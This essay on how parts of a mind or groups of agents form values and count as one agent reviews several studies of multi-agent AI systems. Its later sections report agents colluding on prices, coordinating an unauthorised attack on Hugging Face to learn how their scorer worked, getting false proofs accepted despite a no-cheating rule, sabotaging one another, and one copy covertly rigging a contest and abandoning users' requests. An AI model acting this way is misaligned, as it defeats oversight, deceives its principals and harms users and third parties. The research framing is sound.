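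Wentworth accepts most of what Demski says about the parts of a mind, but denies that the moral claims people hear come from a bargain. In his view, these claims spread mainly because they are good at spreading, even when this works against the values of everyone involved. For example, a slogan that enrages both sides of a dispute may spread further than a compromise both could accept. Demski can reply that he is describing how groups ought to settle conflicts. Wentworth agrees that a word for what an unbiased process would produce would be useful, but says that no such process exists and that "good" isn't that word. His objection also gives reason to doubt that forming values together is always benign, since the process can change what everyone wants and leave them all worse off by their earlier standards.

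Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and metaethics, objects to treating the negotiation as discovery. Suppose one of two investments would double his bargaining power. If goodness is whatever the negotiation produces, he can change what is good by choosing that investment. In Nash's bargaining solution, for example, a party that can do better without a deal gets more from the deal. Treating the negotiation as a process that forms values jointly doesn't remove the problem, since a rich person can also influence which values form by buying newspapers and endowing schools. Demski could reply that the investment changes only what people currently believe to be good, but he would then need a standard of goodness separate from the outcome of the negotiation.

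In another reply, Vladimir Nesov questions whether anyone's values have to merge. Two rival companies can store their data with the same cloud provider without combining it. Similarly, coalitions can share resources, and even run joint projects, while each pursues its own purposes within its own allocation. Goodness would then be about boundaries and coordination rather than anyone's values. This could work for Nora too, since a rota of weeknights and weekends might prevent conflict without changing either part. A rota works less well if one part's use of its evenings affects the other's, as it does when they share a body that gets tired. It also doesn't settle how large each allocation should be, which is what the parts were disagreeing about.

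### Formation or manipulation?

Suppose that after a year Nora no longer wants to work at night. Her parts may have learned from each other, a wellness company may have frightened her with false claims about sleep, or her working part may have lost so often that it gave up. All three histories could produce the same values and behaviour, so we need some way to tell them apart.

Asking the new Nora whether she approves would not detect successful manipulation, because she would approve in that case too. In the discussion of *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, one commenter describes a twelve-year-old girl who loves a style of clothing because older teenagers wear it, and who would be insulted to hear that she was copying them. Wentworth answers that the style is one of her values if it excites her for its own sake, but not if she is only anxious to be liked. He accepts that outside influences can overwrite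 a person's values, as heroin can. He says that people usually want to avoid this beforehand, but that once it has happened they have no particular reason, from their own point of view, to reverse it. If so, Nora's approval afterwards is evidence of what she values now, but not of whether she came to value it fairly.

We could instead ask the earlier Nora. *Legitimate Deliberation*, an essay that appeared eight days after Demski's, defines a version of this test for beliefs. Alice endorses Bob's opinion on a question if, on learning what it was, she would expect to adopt it:

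*P*(Alice)(*X* | *P*(Bob)(*X*) = *p*) = *p*

Bob can also be Alice's own future self. Some philosophers hold that a rational person should always endorse her future opinions in this way, but the essay points out that people forget things and get drunk or exhausted. At lunchtime, Nora has good reason to trust what she will think the next morning but little to trust what she will think at eleven that night.

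The essay raises the issue because of AI. An AI system that endorsed every belief it might later acquire through training would seem easy to correct, but it would also have no objection to manipulating its trainers, because it would endorse whatever they then taught it. The essay therefore recommends that a system trust its future beliefs only as far as it expects them to arise legitimately. It also warns against searching for whatever people would endorse most, because the result would probably exploit a flaw in their judgement.

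Prior endorsement has another weakness as a test of values, which is that it can rule out too much. Callard's student can't fully endorse a love of music that she doesn't yet understand, and a selfish man might reject in advance a change that would make him kind. For this reason it seems better to look at the process of change as well as at either end of it. *Legitimate Deliberation* lists dozens of signs of good reasoning, several of which would apply to changes in values:

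- Nobody designed the reasoning to reach a particular conclusion.
- One could explain it openly to the people it affects, and it would still convince them.
- They had a chance to object.
- The conclusion survives serious attempts to refute it.
- The method would be hard to steer towards a conclusion chosen in advance.

The wellness company fails most of these tests, because its campaign depends on Nora not knowing that the claims are false. A friend who shows her a sound study about sleep passes them, even if the friend hoped to change her mind. But most people pick up their tastes and loyalties in childhood, from parents who had definite conclusions in mind and whom they couldn't yet question. If values had to pass every test, hardly anyone's would qualify.

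Domination needs a different test, because a dominated part may have heard every argument. It may be like the fox in the title of Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If Nora's working part has given up only because it always loses, its old desires should return when the pressure stops, perhaps during a week when she has plenty of time. If they don't return, that is some evidence that the part has really changed, though the effects of thorough indoctrination can also last. We could also ask whether the result would have been different if the parties had the same reasons but different amounts of power. Wei Dai's investor fails this test, since his profits give nobody a new reason to agree with him.

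Under *Legitimate Deliberation*, a commenter objects that people also disagree about which ways of changing their minds are legitimate, and that different answers could lead them to different values. The same is probably true of Nora's parts. Her working part may regard a decision as fair only if she made it with the whole book in mind, while her resting part may distrust anything she decided before she knew how tired she would be. The commenter advises applying the standards we have to the disagreements among them, and taking steps that seem legitimate at the time. Following this advice can correct particular mistakes, but two equally careful people who start with slightly different standards may still end up with different values.

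## When a group counts as one agent, and tests on AI systems

Whether Nora's parts together make an agent is a separate question from how they arrive at their values. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit thinks that when a theory of composite agents puts agents together, the result should also be an agent. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract fails this requirement, because a contract is a different type of thing from the agents who made it. A contract doesn't have beliefs, and we can't combine several contracts into a larger agent by the same rules.

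Most aggregation rules don't meet this requirement. A vote among Nora's parts produces only a decision, such as "go to bed", and even a full ranking of her options leaves out her beliefs. Harsanyi's theorem does describe the whole as an agent, but only because it assumes that the whole maximises expected utility. Logarithmic pooling does better, since Lee and colleagues describe both the parts and the whole as probability distributions.

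Kulveit also wants the theory to represent goals and to cover conflicts between levels. A company may have the goal of making its employees more loyal, and a whole can gain agency at the expense of its parts. Ideally, the theory could also express what it means for a person to treat her own desires kindly instead of suppressing them. He knows of no theory that does all this. In a comment on Kulveit's post, Ngo accepts the aim but dislikes the word "hierarchical", because a theory with three layers doing different jobs would be hierarchical without treating every level alike.

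Kulveit uses Dennett's "intentional stance" to decide whether a particular group is an agent. Taking this stance means predicting what something will do from the beliefs and desires we attribute to it. This often works for a company but works badly for a crowd in a shopping centre, which we can predict better person by person.

A reviewer of Kulveit's post suggests a toy version of the test, in which a choice shows intent if some combination of beliefs and utilities would make it the single best option. Suppose two players can each choose heads, tails or a coin toss, and both toss. Each player's choice can show intent, because tossing is best for a player who wants to match and expects the other to foil any choice of heads or tails. But the pair's joint choice can't show intent, because it makes all four results equally likely, and no utility function ranks an equal chance of four results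 above each individual result. If both had chosen heads, their joint choice could have shown intent, because the pair could have wanted two heads.

### Predicting a group as one agent

The toy model covers a single choice, and many goals are consistent with any single choice. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a stricter test, under which a group is one agent if a simpler model, in which a single agent pursues a single goal, correctly predicts what the group does, including when someone intervenes to change the situation.

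The group is modelled as a causal game, a diagram of decisions, chance events and payoffs, with arrows showing what affects what. Each item in the diagram has a rule that sets its value. The rule for a decision is the player's policy, which may depend on the other rules. For instance, a rational player changes its policy if someone changes the payoffs. The game is in equilibrium when every player's policy is the best reply to everything else.

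The simpler model is a second diagram with fewer items, plus a translation that matches items and changes in the detailed diagram to items and changes in the simpler one. The simpler model is a valid abstraction if making a change in the detailed model, working out what happens and translating the result always gives the same answer as translating the change first and working out what happens in the simpler model.

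On this account, an agent is any decision rule that responds rationally to some utility function in every situation. A stone would then count as an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, so Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its policy changes in at least some situations. The definition meets Kulveit's requirement, because the whole is an agent in the same sense as its parts. It places no conditions on what happens inside the group, whereas List and Pettit require a group agent to have attitudes that it processes consistently.

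### An actor and a critic

Many reinforcement learning systems have an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor tries to get a high prediction from the critic, while the critic tries to make its predictions accurate. Neither component tries to get reward, but the system as a whole seems to.

Suppose Nora had an actor and a critic. If she goes to bed, she has a 0.8 chance of a good morning, and if she finishes the chapter she has a 0.6 chance. A good morning brings a reward with probability 0.9, and a bad one with probability 0.2. An accurate critic then predicts

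Bed: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

Finishing: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

The actor goes to bed. If her editor promises to call with congratulations, the chance of a good morning after finishing rises to 0.9. The critic's prediction for finishing then rises to 0.83, and the actor stays up. A model with a single reward-seeking agent predicts both choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any such probabilities, so the single-agent model is a valid abstraction and the whole system is an agent whose goal is the reward.

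The proof depends on the critic adjusting to the change. If its predictions stayed at their old values, the actor would still go to bed, and the simple model would be wrong. The proof also assumes that the actor and critic face only one decision and always respond perfectly, which isn't true of real ones.

The example explains how a system can have an incentive that its components seem to lack. Earlier work used diagrams to identify what an agent has a reason to influence. Applied to the actor and the critic separately, this method suggests that neither has a reason to influence the state of the world (here, the kind of morning Nora has), though the whole system plainly does. An inspector who checked each component's incentives and found nothing worrying could therefore still be wrong about the system.

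The system's goal also isn't an aggregate of its components' goals. A single agent that maximised the sum of the actor's and critic's utilities would make the predictions too high, because inflating them slightly raises the actor's utility more than it lowers the critic's. The actual system makes accurate predictions and pursues reward, though neither component has reward as its goal. This happens because engineers designed the critic's goal to track reward and the actor's goal to follow the critic.

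### A shared goal without a shared agent

Parts with the same goal can fail the test that the actor and critic pass. Jørgensen and colleagues show this with what is in effect Bacharach's game of High and Low, where both players do best if both choose High. A single agent making both choices would always pick High. But two players who each give the best reply to the other can both keep choosing Low, since neither gains by switching alone. The simple model predicts one result where the detailed model allows two, so the pair isn't one agent.

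The pair does become one agent if each player chooses assuming the other will adapt. So whether a group counts as an agent can depend on how its members reason, even when nobody's goals change.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under two conditions, a group whose members have fixed policies can't be a non-trivial agent. The simple model must keep all the information on which the members' decisions depend, and every change in the simple model must correspond to one that somebody could make in the detailed model. A policy is fixed if it stays the same even when the rules behind everything else change. A roomful of thermostats, for example, reacts to the temperature, but if someone rewires the heaters to cool the room, the thermostats will still switch them on when it gets cold.

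They suggest that results like this could help with safety methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. Debate works only if the debaters are real opponents, so it could fail if they formed a collective agent with some other aim. But this theorem doesn't cover members that adapt, which are the ones people worry about.

### Countries that vote

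Jørgensen and colleagues test the approach on five simulated countries with a total of 1,000 citizens. Each country's citizens vote on how much it will pollute. They like some pollution from their own country but dislike pollution worldwide, so each country's best choice depends on the others. The researchers then make pollution less attractive to various citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and check whether a model with five agents, one per country, can predict the new pollution levels.

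They compare three voting rules. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, payments make honesty their best strategy, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, the country picks the middle vote. Under the random dictator rule, it follows the preference of one citizen drawn at random. They train a neural network on 1,000 examples to map changes in the citizens' preferences to changes in the countries' preferences, then test it on 500 new ones. The table gives the average error in predicted pollution, added up over the five countries. The baseline always predicts that pollution levels stay the same.

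| | Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | Median voting | Random dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the five-agent model | 0.062 | 0.142 | 5.077 |
| Error of the baseline | 1.254 | 1.248 | 4.645 |
| Improvement on the baseline | 95.0% | 88.6% | −9.3% |

For the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, the researchers also proved that each country is exactly one agent. The citizens' utility functions all have the same shape, and their sum has that shape too, so in this case adding up utilities does turn a group into an agent.

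The result for median voting is less convincing than it looks. In the five-agent model, a country's pollution *q* depends on the world total *Q* and on two numbers that describe its preferences, α and δ:

*q* = α/2 − δ*Q*

The neural network can set α for each country based on the change to every citizen in the world. Setting α to 2(*q* + δ*Q*) reproduces whatever levels the votes produce. So a network could fit almost any voting rule whose results can be predicted from the citizens' preferences, whether or not the countries behave as if they had goals. A stricter test would let a country's preferences depend only on its own citizens, then check whether the country responds correctly to its neighbours.

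The random dictator's failure is also hard to interpret, because no model can predict which citizen the draw will pick. After a draw, each country acts exactly like a single agent with the chosen citizen's goals, then like a different agent after the next draw. This matters for coalitional agency, because Ngo favours this kind of lottery for settling a coalition's values. An agent that used it for each decision would have a clear goal each time but no lasting goal. Drawing once and keeping the result would avoid this problem. Jørgensen and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept and don't claim that it is realistic.

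### Ten guessers and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tests AI systems for a weaker property, integration, which is roughly whether the agents work as a team or only as separate individuals. Ten copies of a language model each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and their guesses have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know how many of them there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

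If the target is 125 and all ten agents keep halving the range, they each guess 25, then 12, 18, 15 and 13, for totals of 250, 120, 180, 150 and 130. Then they are stuck, because 12 each is too low and 13 each is too high. Ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten, so to reach 125, some agents have to guess 12 while others guess 13.

Riedl used three prompts. The plain prompt contained an explanation of the game and an instruction to search by halving the range. The persona prompt added a character, such as a Serbian engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. The third prompt kept the character and added an instruction to think about what the others might guess, what roles they might be playing, and how to complement them.

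The main measures look for synergy, which is information that several things provide together but not separately. A light with two switches is an example. If it is on whenever exactly one switch is up, knowing the position of either switch tells us nothing about the light, but knowing both tells us everything. One measure takes every pair of agents and asks how much their present guesses jointly reveal about their next guesses that neither reveals alone. Another compares the group with its members:

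*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σ*ₖ* *I*(*Xₖ*,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁)

*V* is the group's error (its total minus the target), *Xₖ* is agent *k*'s guess, and *I* measures how much the first quantity reveals about the second. *S* is positive if the group's present error reveals more about its next error than the sum of what each guess reveals on its own. If several agents provide the same information, the sum counts it several times, so *S* can be negative even when there is synergy. Riedl compares the scores with those from shuffled data to check that they don't arise by chance.

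With 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents per prompt, the pairwise measure was significant for 37 per cent of groups with the plain prompt, 44 per cent with personas, and 18 per cent with the third prompt. On the measure *S*, only about 3.5 per cent of groups were individually significant at the 5 per cent level, which is no more than chance would produce, although the combined tests were highly significant.

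The third prompt was the only one with which three agents' guesses, taken together, predicted the group's next error better than the shuffled data did. But the three agents' guesses predicted it no better than those of the best two, so Riedl concludes that the groups became stable through alignment between pairs rather than anything more complex. More of the groups given this prompt also had members with consistently different habits, some guessing high and others low.

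None of this made GPT-4.1 significantly more successful at the game. Synergy didn't predict success by itself, and neither did redundancy, the information that agents share. Groups with both did better. Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups for each prompt, and they succeeded at these rates:

| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
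| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% |

For three of the four models, asking the agents to think about one another gave a lower success rate than personas alone. The smallest model failed most of the time, even though at least 80 per cent of its groups had members with measurably different habits, so agents can evidently differ without complementing one another.

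The findings also depend on how the data are analyzed. When Riedl divided the guesses into three categories instead of two and removed steady trends over time, he found synergy on the pairwise measure with the first two prompts but not with the third. When he instead removed the behavior expected of agents that halve the range without coordinating, he found synergy only with the third. He lists other limits, including the single task and short runs of data.

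### Synergy without a shared goal

Even a perfect measure of synergy wouldn't show that a group has a goal. Two chess players, for example, jointly determine the position after the next two moves, and it can't be predicted from either player's plans alone, but one wants White to win and the other wants Black to win. Riedl himself warns against inferring sophisticated thought from synergy, which also arises among simple reinforcement learners and in basic processes of social contagion.

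A group can also have a shared goal without much synergy. If ten people push a car in the same direction, we can roughly infer from any one person's effort what the others are doing. In Riedl's game, the shared goal came from the prompt, which told every agent to help the group reach the number. The third prompt also asked for complementary roles, so the agents were partly following instructions when they took on those roles.

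Riedl's records also include an example of conflict inside a single model. Qwen3, a reasoning model, writes out a chain of thought before it answers, and it often couldn't stop reasoning. It would choose the midpoint, note that it also had to adjust to the others, move away, note the instruction to use the midpoint, and start again. Riedl reduced the problem by telling the model to repeat its last guess if it reconsidered more than once.

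This resembles Nora at her desk, and it fits Kulveit's suggestion that training might leave an AI system with several smaller ones inside it, such as one that tracks helpfulness and another that tracks harmlessness. But two lines of thought in a transcript needn't be two agents. Both of Qwen3's strategies served the same goal, and both came from the prompt. To show that they were sub-agents, we would need evidence that each pursued its own aim in new situations, for example by resisting attempts to suppress it.

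### Outcomes that no member favours

Whether AI systems form collective agents matters partly because a group might pursue a goal that none of its members has. Developers mostly test models one at a time, so they could miss such a goal. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) show in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that something similar can happen with a simple convention.

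Their agents meet in random pairs, and each chooses one of two words. Both gain if they choose the same word and lose if they don't. Each agent remembers its recent meetings, and all the agents in a group use the same model. To simulate large groups, the researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word given each possible memory, then ran the game using those probabilities.

In groups of 24, interaction sometimes created a preference where agents had none, sometimes strengthened the one they started with, and sometimes reversed it. Llama agents with empty memories preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". A large enough group always settled on the same word if it settled at all, though the size required ranged from two agents to about ten thousand. Two models with nearly the same starting preference between "her" and "his" could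 end up with opposite conventions.

Neither linear nor logarithmic pooling could produce a reversal. If every part has the same distribution, both rules return it unchanged. The reversal happens because each meeting changes what the agents are likely to say next, and the models react more strongly to some memories than to others. So these groups are better described as a process that changes its parts than as a function applied to fixed inputs.

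However, each agent was trying to match its partner, and the winning word was a by-product, so it would be a stretch to say the group wanted that word. Similarly, drivers in a country can end up on the left without the country preferring the left.

### Groups of agents observed in 2026

Agents with more freedom coordinate in more complicated ways. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a market in which three to eight agents sold the same product, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

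A cartel like this might pass the test of Jørgensen and colleagues. To find out, we would need to change the wholesale price or the customers' demand and see whether the sellers moved to the price a single monopolist would choose. If they only copied one another, their prices would match but would often differ from the monopolist's. Even if they passed, their collective goal would be familiar, since each seller also benefits from high prices.

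The same agents can reason poorly as a group. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew pointed to the wrong option, while facts that only individual members knew pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups of the best model, Mythos 5, did so about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of the other models between 17 and 36 per cent. One therefore couldn't predict the groups' votes by treating each group as a single agent that knew everything its members knew.

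One striking case of coordination arose by accident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a six-day investigation at OpenAI into how the company's agents had jointly attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents coordinated for several days on an unauthorised message board. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated used the board, and 700 took part in the attack. The agents were apparently trying to find out how the program that scored their work operated.

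By Kulveit's informal test, the 700 were one agent if we can predict what they did better from what the group wanted than from what each member wanted. This is hard to judge because both explanations predict a lot of cooperation. An agent that wanted a good score for itself had good reason to read a board full of useful advice and to post questions on it.

The criterion of Jørgensen and colleagues would separate the two explanations, but only with experiments. One experiment would let some agents get the score they wanted before the joint effort was finished. They should keep working for the others if they were parts of one agent with one goal, and leave if each was pursuing only its own goal. Another would give a few agents a private way to succeed that would set the others back. Investigators can look for such cases in the records afterward, but they can't arrange them. They would also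 have to explain where the agent's boundary lay, since some 500 agents used the board without joining in.

Riedl's measures would need a record of what each agent did at each step. The group would very probably score well, because agents who read and answer one another's messages affect one another's next moves, so a high score would be weak evidence that they had a common goal. The auctions that Chang and colleagues designed raise the opposite problem, because the bidders make up a competent whole with a clear goal that none of them needs to know about.

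### Copies of the same model

Much of this coordination has a simpler explanation. Agents that run on the same model, with similar prompts and information, tend to do the same things, so a thousand of them can look organised when each is just reacting to its situation. Anthropic reports that when 30 agents started building a computer game at the same moment, 18 of them gave the first version of their code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". It also reports that agents who could write a story about anything repeatedly came up with "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

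We can test this explanation by running the copies separately. If isolated agents make the same choice, we don't need a group to explain the agreement. They would probably choose the same name for the game's code. The attack on Hugging Face looks different, because the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and people who already think alike don't need that many to do the same thing. Still, shared training may explain why so many of the agents found the same suggestions appealing.

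A group can still be unsafe even if it doesn't count as a single agent. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a system with limited capacity, and each kept sending requests to get its own jobs accepted. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. This left every agent worse off, though there was no collective agent that wanted this result.

Sharing a model also does not guarantee that agents behave alike. In *Import AI 472*, Clark describes a study in which Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical problems. All the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a prompt that forbade cheating. After about an hour, one agent found a way to get false proofs accepted, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems. But only 9 per cent of the agents used the trick readily. Another 5 per cent hesitated and then gave in to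 competitive pressure, 24 per cent refused and protested, and 62 per cent never noticed.

A defender of the deflationary view can say that these agents had seen different things by then, so their contexts were no longer similar. That seems right, but it also means that agents can change each other's behaviour. The 5 per cent who gave in had started out honest and changed because of what the others were doing. Clark worries that as agents find their own ways to communicate, such makeshift collectives will more easily develop misaligned goals. The protests in DeepMind's study suggest that communication can also spread objections, though the protesters had no means of enforcing them.

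Different instructions are enough to turn copies of the same model against one another. Anthropic told three copies to rewrite one piece of software, each in a different programming language, but didn't tell them about one another. The copies soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging one another's work. Most of the conflicts between copies of the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended by force or did not end. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of 120 runs ended in a truce.

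In several of those runs, the copies agreed to hold a contest to see which programming language performed best, and the losers accepted the winner's version and gave up what their users had asked for. From that point, modelling the three copies as one agent with one goal might well have predicted their behaviour. They reached this agreement through a procedure they had chosen themselves, which is close to what Ngo hopes a coalition would do. But the copy that favoured Rust had looked for criteria that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win on, and it reminded itself not to let the others notice.
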